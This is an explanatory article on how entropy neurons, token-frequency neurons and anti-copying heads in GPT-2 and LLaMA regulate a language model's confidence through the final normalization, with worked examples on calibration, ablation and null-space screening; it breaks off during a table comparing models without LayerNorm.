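# Entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons in the regulation of language model confidence

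## Confidence, calibration and the last steps of a language model

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its prediction is more confident when the probability is concentrated on fewer tokens. For example, a model gives nearly all of the probability to one token after "The capital of France is", but spreads it over many after "My favourite colour is".

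Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the individual parts of a neural network compute, have found parts near the end of language models that raise or lower the model's confidence. Entropy neurons flatten or sharpen the whole distribution and leave the order of the tokens almost unchanged. Token-frequency neurons move the distribution towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in the training text. Anti-copying heads, which some papers call negative heads or anti-induction heads, lower the probability of tokens that the model is about to repeat from its context. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how entropy neurons work and discovered token-frequency neurons. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, analysed one anti-copying head in detail. Much of the evidence in both papers comes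 from GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Interpretability researchers like to use it largely because it is tiny by current standards.

### From the residual stream to a probability

GPT-2 and its successors are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small. The stream starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token at that position, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and all the outputs so far. The later experiments depend on this additivity, because it lets a researcher subtract one component's contribution and see what changes.

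Two sorts of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. One part of a head determines which earlier tokens it draws on (which tokens it "attends to"), and a separate part determines what it adds to the stream as a result. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output independently. After them comes the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position alone:

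$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied entry by entry, and a neuron is one entry of its output. Neuron $i$ has an activation $n_i$, a number that varies with the text, and a fixed vector of output weights $w^{(i)}$. It adds $n_i w^{(i)}$ to the stream, so it can only move the stream along one line.

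After the last layer the model normalizes the stream. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

That is, subtract the mean of the entries, divide by their standard deviation (the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero), then multiply and shift each entry by learned amounts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Newer models mostly use a simpler step, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed because they suspected that subtracting the mean was dispensable:

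$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

RMSNorm divides the stream by the root mean square of its $d$ entries. Unlike LayerNorm, it does not subtract the mean or add a shift. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use RMSNorm. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) points out that the two normalizations give the same result before the learned adjustments if the vector's mean is already zero. Both include the division, which is the step that matters for confidence.

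The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then maps the normalized stream to one score per vocabulary token, the logits $z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)$. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. Last comes the softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Halving every logit changes them to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which keeps the order but lowers the confidence. Engineers rescale logits deliberately when they divide them by a number called the temperature. The final normalization can have much the same effect inside the model. If the scale of the residual stream doubles while the part that determines the logits stays the same, the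 logits halve (apart from the constant that $\beta$ contributes). Entropy neurons regulate confidence in this way.

### Entropy, loss and the price of confidence

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the toy distribution above has an entropy of 0.83, and halving the logits raises it to 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. A low-entropy prediction is confident but may still be wrong.

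During training, the model pays a loss at every token, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over the true distribution $p$ of next tokens, this is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

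The entropy $H(p)$ is the uncertainty in the text itself, and no model can remove it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from predicting $q$ when the true distribution is $p$. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode samples from $p$ with a code built for $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value, so it is worth checking which distribution a paper puts first.

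Overconfidence raises a language model's loss much more when the model is wrong than it lowers the loss when the model is right. Suppose, for example, that token A follows a certain context 80% of the time and token B the other 20%.

| Probability given to A | Loss when A comes | Loss when B comes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |

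Raising the probability of A from 0.80 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.21 when A occurs and raises it by 3.00 when B occurs. The overconfident model therefore has a higher average loss than one that splits its probability evenly, even though its top guess is right four times in five. McDougall and colleagues base one of their tentative explanations of anti-copying heads on this asymmetry. Once a token's probability is close to one, a further rise in its logit barely lowers the loss if the prediction is right but still adds to the loss if it is wrong.

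### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each gets about 80 of them right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size:

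$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 200 predictions, split evenly between two bins. The first bin has an average confidence of 0.90, and 75 of its 100 predictions are right. The second has an average confidence of 0.55, and 50 of its 100 predictions are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap weighted by bin size, is 0.10.

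Because ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, it cannot by itself distinguish an overconfident model from an underconfident one. Good calibration also doesn't make predictions useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on cross-entropy should produce calibration. The argument considers the set of outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and defines $\delta$ as the gap between the total probability the model gives this set and the set's total probability in the training distribution. If we multiply the model's probabilities for the set by a factor $s$ and renormalize, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$,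 at $s = 1$, has size exactly $\delta$. When $\delta$ isn't zero, some small rescaling would lower the loss, so a model at a local minimum should have closed the gap. The argument covers only a single threshold, so it is weaker than a guarantee of low ECE. It also assumes a model flexible enough to carry out the rescaling, and a component that can turn confidence up or down is one way for a network to have that flexibility.

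The evidence mostly indicates that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that this holds even for the meaning of whole answers, though their training objective only concerns tokens. Further training into a chat assistant makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured ECE on the four answer options of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. ECE was 0.07 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.17 for the chat version, compared with 0.04 and 0.24 for Qwen3 4B, and 0.06 and 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-2 is a base model, so its confidence-regulating parts are a product of next-token prediction and not of chat training. Choosing among four answer letters is also a much narrower test than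 predicting running text, where the model has to weigh tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

Training with cross-entropy can also produce badly overconfident models, as Guo and colleagues found for many of the image and document classifiers they studied. Once such a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, and that confidence is misplaced on new examples. One image classifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, and dividing its logits by a single well-chosen temperature reduced this to 1.3% without changing any of its top guesses. Since adjusting one number can correct a classifier's confidence this much, it is at least plausible that a handful of neurons could do something similar inside a language model, and they could also respond to each context separately.

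### Removing a component, and reading a half-finished prediction

To find out what a component contributes, researchers remove it and compare the outputs. The crude way is to set its output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value for a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, the rest of the network has adapted to a value of about 5, and zero may throw later layers into states that they never met in training. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average $\bar n_i$ over a sample of text instead, so the residual stream becomes

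$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,w^{(i)}$$

Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average, which keeps the constant part of the neuron's contribution and removes only the part that depends on context. The same method works for an attention head, using its average output vector. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation was too aggressive, and that a stripped-down model needed more of its original components to keep performing well. The effect of an ablation can be measured by the change in loss, the change in entropy, or the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions. These measures can disagree. For example, an ablation may change the predictions substantially but barely change the average loss, because better predictions on some tokens offset worse ones on others.

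The logit lens answers a different need: it shows what the model would predict if it stopped early. The method comes from a blogger, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, and consists of taking the residual stream $x_\ell$ after some intermediate layer $\ell$ and sending it straight through the last steps. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) writes it, in slightly different notation, as

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell)\bigr)$$

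In GPT-2, the result is often nonsense in the earliest layers, then a shallow guess with roughly the right part of speech, then something close to the final answer well before the last layer. Copying can happen later than this. When a text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 settled on the second "plasma" only in its very last layers.

The logit lens gives only a partial view, as its inventor admitted, because the residual stream can carry information that doesn't look like a prediction. It also works poorly on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, another open model, in which the logit lens yields nothing interpretable before layer 21. It works well enough on GPT-2 that McDougall and colleagues could use it to see which tokens the model was about to copy when their anti-copying head acted.

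### Induction heads and the problem of repetition

Much of that copying comes from induction heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define these heads by two properties, prefix matching and copying. Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that followed the current token last time. Copying means that the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head promotes "sat". The researchers test for both properties on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice, so phrases remembered from training can't help.

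The mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information to each position about the token just before it. The induction head then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. This rule applies to any pair of tokens, and it is often right in ordinary text, where names recur.

Sometimes, though, a model copies when it shouldn't. After "All's fair in love and", early parts of GPT-2 Small predict "love" again instead of "war". An anti-copying head then attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. They also measured its effects on confidence, but left open whether the head exists because it corrects overconfidence or whether the better calibration is a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

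A third possibility is habituation, in which a response weakens simply because a stimulus is repeated. Anti-copying heads may be responding to repetition itself rather than correcting overconfidence. The two explanations can be distinguished when the repeated token is the right continuation and the model's confidence in it is justified. A head that corrects overconfidence should then have little effect, while one that responds to repetition should still lower the token's probability.

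## How to find entropy neurons and measure their effect

### Large weights that barely reach the logits

Developers usually train language models with weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the weights. Training therefore tends to shrink large output weights unless they lower the loss by more than the penalty. No later layer uses the output of a neuron in the last layer, so the neuron can change the prediction only through the final normalization and the unembedding. Yet some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 have very large output weights that barely change the logits when multiplied by the unembedding.

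Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, found neurons like this while building a tool that graphs GPT-2's computation. They ran the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active (out of 4,096) more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but the logit lens turned the weights into distributions closer to uniform than those of other neurons. Katz and Belinkov named them regularization neurons and suggested that they might add a constant bias to the residual stream.

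They didn't intervene on the model to test the idea that these neurons add a constant bias. If that were all the neurons did, mean ablation shouldn't change the model's output, because it leaves a constant contribution in place. But the output did change when Stolfo and colleagues later mean-ablated neurons of this type in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. A constant bias can therefore be only part of the explanation, at least for those neurons.

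Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, independently found such neurons and named them "entropy neurons". They were comparing copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. Because of weight decay, they expected the neurons with the largest weight norm (the length of the vector of output weights) to be interesting. Most of these neurons simply responded to the token that marks the beginning of a text. But in one copy of GPT-2 Medium, neuron 23.945 (number 945 in layer 23, counting layers from zero) had both the fifteenth-largest norm in the model and the lowest variance in its effects on the logits.

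Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the neuron's large output increased the scale of the residual stream, so that the final normalization shrank the logits. To test this, they fixed the neuron's activation at various values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As the activation increased, the normalization scale and the entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the true next token mostly stayed the same. The loss went up or down depending on whether the model had initially been underconfident or overconfident.

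They also found a neuron with the opposite effect, 22.2882, one layer earlier. Its output weights point in nearly the opposite direction to the first neuron's, with a cosine of −0.886. Fixing neuron 22.2882 at larger values decreased the normalization scale and the entropy. GPT-2 Small has an even more extreme pair.

Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that forcing an activation to a chosen value shows what a neuron can do, which may differ from what it does on ordinary text. They also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy. One possible reason is that the residual stream already has a large component in the direction opposite to the neuron's output, so the output cancels part of that component and reduces the stream's norm instead of increasing it.

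### Screening neurons by their weights

Stolfo and colleagues turned these observations into a procedure. They looked only at neurons in the last layer, because earlier neurons can also affect the prediction through later layers. The first steps use only the model's weights.

The first step is to simplify the weights in ways that leave the model's predictions unchanged. This involves multiplying the learned scaling $\gamma$ of the final normalization into the unembedding, subtracting from each column of the unembedding its average over the vocabulary, and subtracting from each neuron's output weights their own mean, which LayerNorm would remove anyway. Without the second adjustment, a direction that raises all the logits equally would look important, although it has no effect on the probabilities.

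They then compare two numbers for each neuron. One is the weight norm $\|w\|$. The other, which they call LogitVar, measures how unevenly the neuron affects the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_{t}\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\|u_t\|\,\|w\|}\right)$$

Here $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding for token $t$. The fraction is the cosine between that row and the neuron's output weights, and the variance is taken over all tokens in the vocabulary. A neuron with cosines of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for three tokens strongly raises the first token's logit relative to the last's, and its LogitVar is 0.17. A neuron with cosines of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 has a LogitVar of about 0.00007. Because the formula divides by $\|w\|$, small weights alone don't give a neuron a low LogitVar.

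The formula requires the norm of each row of the unembedding, because each token has its own row. Stolfo and colleagues describe the norm as column-wise, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which uses the same measure, specifies a row-wise norm.

Most of the 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small have either a moderate norm or a clear effect on particular tokens. A few have both a large norm and a very low LogitVar. Stolfo and colleagues selected six of these for closer study: 11.584, 11.1611, 11.2123, 11.2378, 11.2870 and 11.2910.

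### Directions that the unembedding almost ignores

How can a large vector have so little effect on the logits? The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions and the model has 50,257 logits, so there is plenty of room for every direction in the stream to affect the prediction. Stolfo and colleagues looked for directions that don't, using the singular value decomposition of the unembedding:

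$$W_U = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value $\sigma_j$ in the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$. If the normalized stream moves one unit along direction $j$, the logit vector moves a distance of $\sigma_j$. Sorting the directions by singular value therefore ranks them by how much the unembedding amplifies them.

In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply around index 755 and stay close to zero. The last dozen or so directions form what Stolfo and colleagues call the effective null space; in a true null space, the singular values would be exactly zero. They found this striking because the model seems to give up some of its capacity to express predictions. All six of their neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

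This suggests a second way to scren neurons, which is to measure the share of the output weights that lies in the effective null space. If the columns of $V_0$ are the $k$ directions with the smallest singular values, the share for neuron $i$ is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\|V_0^{\top} w^{(i)}\|}{\|w^{(i)}\|}$$

$\rho$ is 1 for a neuron that writes only to the effective null space and 0 for a neuron that writes nothing to it. Because $\rho$ is a ratio of lengths, a neuron with a $\rho$ of 0.8 has 64% of its squared length in the effective null space, not 80%.

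Stolfo and colleagues used $k = 12$ for GPT-2 Small and $k = 40$ for LLaMA2 7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. A random direction would have a $\rho$ of roughly $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This is about 0.13 for GPT-2 Small and 0.10 for LLaMA2 7B, so a value near 1 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

A high $\rho$ and a low LogitVar are not independent evidence. If the unembedding hardly amplifies a neuron's output, the neuron's effects on the logits will be small, and so will their variance. Both measures describe the neuron's weights, so neither shows that the neuron does anything when the model reads text.

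### Total effect and direct effect

The next step is to ablate the neuron and measure how much of the resulting change comes through the normalization scale. A small invented example shows how this effect differs from the neuron's direct effect on the logits.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. After LayerNorm has subtracted the mean, the residual stream has a length of 10, and the model's logits are 4, 2 and 0. Now suppose that an entropy neuron adds 7.5 units more than its average, in a direction that is perpendicular to the stream and that the unembedding ignores. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new length is

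$$\sqrt{10^2 + 7.5^2} = 12.5$$

LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of the entries, which is proportional to this length, so the part of the stream that determines the logits shrinks to 10/12.5 = 0.8 of its previous size. If we ignore the constants $\epsilon$ and $\beta$, the logits shrink by the same factor.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Loss if this token comes next | Change in loss |
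|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 → 3.2 | 0.867 → 0.805 | 0.143 → 0.217 | +0.074 |
| B | 2 → 1.6 | 0.117 → 0.162 | 2.143 → 1.817 | −0.326 |
| C | 0 → 0 | 0.016 → 0.033 | 4.143 → 3.417 | −0.726 |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.58. The neuron has made the model less confident without promoting any particular token.

Mean ablation would remove the extra 7.5 units and undo these changes. Stolfo and colleagues call the average size of the resulting change in loss the total effect of the neuron. With $x$ and $x^{-i}$ for the residual stream before and after the ablation, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, it is

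$$\mathrm{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)) - \mathcal{L}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x^{-i}))\bigr|$$

To get the direct effect, they repeat the ablation but keep the normalization scale at the value it had before:

$$\mathrm{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\mathcal{L}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)) - \mathcal{L}\!\left(W_U\!\left(\frac{x^{-i} - m(x^{-i})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta\right)\right)\right|$$

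The only difference is that the denominator uses the variance of $x$ instead of that of $x^{-i}$. In the example, the scale would stay at the value for a length of 12.5. The direct effect of removing the extra 7.5 units would then be zero, because the unembedding ignores them, although the total effect is not zero.

The quantity $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ summarizes the comparison. It equals 1 for the neuron in the example. For an ordinary neuron that raises the logit of one token and hardly changes the length of the stream, the direct and total effects are almost the same, so the quantity is near 0. It can be negative if the change in scale partly cancels the direct effect.

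Stolfo and colleagues compare a neuron's direct effect with its total effect, rather than measuring the effect of the changed scale by itself. A neuron with large weights could strongly promote one token and also change the scale a great deal, so the scale measurement alone would give it a high score even though it isn't an entropy neuron. With the comparison, a neuron scores high only if its direct effect is relatively small.

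They ran the test on GPT-2 Small with 25,600 tokens (100 sequences of 256) from C4, a large collection of web text, and compared their six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons. Total and direct effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but they differed substantially for the entropy neurons. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

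The same relationship held across every neuron in the last layer. The neurons with the highest $\rho$ were also the ones whose effect depended most on the normalization scale. This is better evidence than the six neurons alone because it doesn't depend on which neurons the researchers picked. It also links a property computed from the weights to an effect they could measure only by running the model.

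LLaMA2 7B has a distinct group of neurons with the same two properties, although it uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. Stolfo and colleagues used 30 sequences for this model instead of 100. In a separate experiment on 4,000 tokens, they mean-ablated the model's last-layer neurons and measured how much the entropy changed and how often the top prediction changed. Ablating some neurons that depended on the normalization scale changed the entropy considerably but rarely changed the top prediction. Results for five other models were broadly similar, though the strength of the effect varied.

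### When a flatter prediction lowers the loss

The total effect uses the absolute change in loss, so it doesn't show whether a neuron helps or harms the model. In the example, the neuron raises the loss by 0.07 if A comes next and lowers it by 0.73 if C does. Whether it lowers the loss on average depends on how often each token follows.

Let $s$ be the factor by which the normalization rescales the logits. If the true probabilities are $p_k$ and the model's probabilities at scale $s$ are $q_k(s)$, the slope of the average loss is

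$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_k q_k(s)\,z_k - \sum_k p_k\,z_k$$

The first sum is the average logit under the model's predicted distribution, and the second is the average logit of the actual next tokens. If the first is larger, the model puts too much probability on the tokens it ranks highest, and a small reduction in $s$ lowers the loss. If the second is larger, the model puts too little probability on them, and reducing $s$ raises the loss.

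If the model in the example is calibrated, so that A, B and C come next with probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the neuron increases the average loss by 0.015. If A instead comes next only 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, the neuron reduces the average loss by 0.086. The neuron reduces the loss whenever A comes next less than about 83% of the time, assuming that B and C share the rest in the proportions that the model predicts. The model's probability for A is 87%, so the neuron helps even when the model is only mildly overconfident.

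Training could apply the same correction in every context without a neuron, by shrinking all the entries of the unembedding. An entropy neuron improves on this only if its activation varies with the context and is higher when the model is more overconfident.

The example also helps to explain why an ablation can change entropy much more than loss. In the calibrated case, the neuron raises the entropy by 0.14, nearly ten times as much as it raises the average loss. The loss is at its minimum there, so a small change in scale barely affects it, while the entropy changes roughly in proportion to the change in scale. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium also changed the entropy much more than the loss. In versions of the model without LayerNorm, the ablation had almost no effect on the loss.

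### Two entropy neurons on ordinary text

Stolfo and colleagues examined neuron 11.2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, token by token. They used a variant of mean ablation that they call clipping, which resets the neuron's activation to its mean only when the activation is above the mean. This removes the unusually high activations, which are the ones that should be flattening the prediction.

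Stolfo and colleagues compared the change in loss at each token with the loss before clipping, and also recorded the rank of the correct token in the model's predictions. The intact neuron slightly raised the loss where the model's prediction was right and lowered it where the model was confident and wrong, which they describe as hedging.

In one passage from C4, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", which would have completed the word "Mesotherapy", but the text continued differently. Neuron 11.2378 was active at this point and reduced the resulting spike in loss, although "otherapy" remained the model's top prediction.

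The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, behaves similarly. Clipping it significantly lowered the entropy of the model's predictions. The loss then rose where the model was wrong and fell where it was right.

These results confirm that both neurons flatten predictions on ordinary text, which the earlier experiments with fixed activations couldn't establish. The results are weaker evidence that the neurons improve calibration, because anything that flattens a distribution raises the loss when the top token is correct and lowers it when a very unlikely token is correct, so a neuron that was active at random would produce the same pattern.

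Showing that an entropy neuron corrects overconfidence requires finding that it is more active where the model is overconfident, or that removing it raises the average loss and not only the loss on wrong predictions. The "Mes" passage fits the first criterion, but it is a single example. Repeated text allows a more systematic test because it reliably makes a model very confident.

The evidence also concerns only next-token probabilities. A chat model can state its confidence in words, for example by saying it is 90% sure of an answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats the work on entropy neurons as evidence about the calibration of the output, not about how a model arrives at the confidence it reports.

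### Ways to miss them or misidentify them

Direct logit attribution, a common interpretability method, can miss entropy neurons. It multiplies each component's output by the unembedding to see which tokens the component promotes. The method usually treats the normalization scale as fixed so that the contributions add up to the logits. In the three-token example, it would assign the neuron a contribution of zero, even though the neuron lowers the probability of A from 0.867 to 0.805. Freezing the scale helps find entropy neurons only if one also measures their effect when the scale can change.

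Weight norm identifies entropy neurons less reliably than the early work suggested. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) looked for entropy neurons in five models. In GPT-2, the neurons with low LogitVar and high $\rho$ had large norms, but in Llama-3-8B they had smaller norms than the other neurons. The paper therefore selected neurons by LogitVar and $\rho$ alone. This gave 12 of the 8,192 last-layer neurons in Phi-1.5 and about ten of 14,336 in Llama-3-8B.

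A neuron with small output weights could still matter, because it adds its activation multiplied by those weights to the residual stream, and a large activation can make up for a small norm. The argument from weight decay gave researchers a good reason to look at neurons with large norms, but it doesn't imply that every entropy neuron must have one.

The criteria used to select entropy neurons affect what later studies can conclude. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* examined whether entropy neurons explain why chat models and other post-trained models differ in confidence from their base models. It selected the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest norms. The selected neurons largely overlapped between base and post-trained models and had very similar weight statistics, so the paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the differences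 in confidence.

That conclusion may be too strong. The models included Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model in which the norm was misleading, so the recipe may have discarded some of the relevant neurons. It also returns ten neurons for every model, whether or not they affect the entropy. Even if the right neurons have the same weights before and after post-training, their activations could differ. Ablating the neurons in both versions of a model would address these problems more directly than comparing weights.

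The value of $\rho$ also depends on $k$, the number of directions included in the effective null space. Stolfo and colleagues used 12 for GPT-2 Small, while Tighidet and colleagues used 40 for the same model. Going from 12 to 40 raises the $\rho$ of a random vector from about 0.13 to 0.23. Enlarging the space never lowers a neuron's $\rho$, so comparing values from different papers requires checking $k$.

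Finally, some components point into the effective null space and have little influence on entropy. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits the residual stream into many learned directions, or latents, only a few of which are active at a time. They studied the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and measured the share of each latent's input weights that lay in the ten directions the unembedding amplifies least. This share was below 0.2 for 99.6% of latents.

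They then removed the information along the most strongly aligned latents from the residual stream, one latent at a time, and compared the changes in entropy with those for 50 random latents. Some of the aligned latents had a much larger effect than the random ones. The effect of the strongest shrank when the researchers froze the normalization scale, as it does for entropy neurons. But other latents in the same subspace had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that these may carry a different signal, possibly one related to attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first in a text) that many attention heads attend to when no other token is relevant to them.

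## How to check that entropy neurons work through normalization

If entropy neurons work through the final normalization, they should stop working in a model without it. Stolfo and colleagues imitated such a model by holding the normalization scale fixed while they ablated a neuron. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes a more drastic experiment that removed normalization from the whole network.

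### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

The researchers kept LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean and its learned adjustments, which are simple linear steps, and replaced only the divisor with a constant:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\bar\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation of the residual stream at that point in the network. The researchers measured it when they made the replacement and then kept it fixed. Because this divisor stays the same, a neuron that lengthens the residual stream no longer shrinks the logits.

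GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream before every attention layer and MLP, and again at the end. Replacing all of these normalizations at once ruined the model, so the researchers replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned the model on web text in between. In GPT-2 Medium, they started with the normalizations before the MLPs, then replaced those before the attention layers, and reached the final one at training step 188 of 500. Each training step used about half a million tokens. They also added a penalty to the training loss that kept the standard deviation of the final residual stream similar across token positions. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy for the same number of steps with its normalization intact and without the penalty.

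Models without normalization predict text almost as well as models with it. On held-out web text, GPT-2 Medium had a loss of 2.764 without normalization, compared with 2.739 for the control. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap.

To find the entropy neurons, the researchers ranked last-layer neurons by the ratio of weight norm to LogitVar. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 ranked highest in the original GPT-2 Medium, in the control and in the model without normalization. The researchers then mean-ablated these three neurons on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from The Pile, a large and varied text collection. In the original model, the ablation lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without normalization, neither entropy nor loss changed measurably, although the neurons still had large weights that pointed mostly into the effective null space.

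The account predicts this result, but the result is partly a matter of arithmetic. With a constant divisor, a neuron in the last layer can affect the logits only through the unembedding, which barely amplifies the directions these neurons write to. The experiment therefore mainly confirms, in a different model and by a different method, that almost none of the neurons' effect goes through the direct route.

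The added penalty may also have made the three neurons' activations nearly constant, because it discouraged the changes in the stream's length that entropy neurons cause. Mean ablation has no effect on a neuron whose activation doesn't vary, so the ablation would have shown no effect for that reason too. Comparing the neurons' activations before and after fine-tuning could rule this out, but examining their weights can't.

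The small gap in loss limits how much entropy neurons can contribute to GPT-2 Medium's performance. Removing normalization disabled them, along with everything else that depended on the division, and raised the model's loss on web text by only 0.025 once the rest of the network had adapted. The adapted network may regulate its confidence in some other way.

Components other than entropy neurons also act through the scale. The researchers compared two estimates of how much each attention head in GPT-2 Small contributes to the logit of the correct token. One, direct logit attribution, treats the scale as fixed. The other comes from subtracting the head's output and measuring the change in the logit. On average, the two differed by 49% of the measured change. Without normalization they were identical. An attention head can therefore have a sizeable effect through normalization without being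 a dedicated regulator of confidence. Entropy neurons differ from such heads because they have little effect except through normalization.

### Why the model became overconfident

Removing the normalization also made the models more confident than the originals and less well calibrated.

| Model | Version | Mean entropy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Original | 2.86 | 0.019 |
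| GPT-2 Medium | Without normalization | 2.53 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 XL | Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| GPT-2 XL | Plain fine-tuning | 2.358 | 0.022 |
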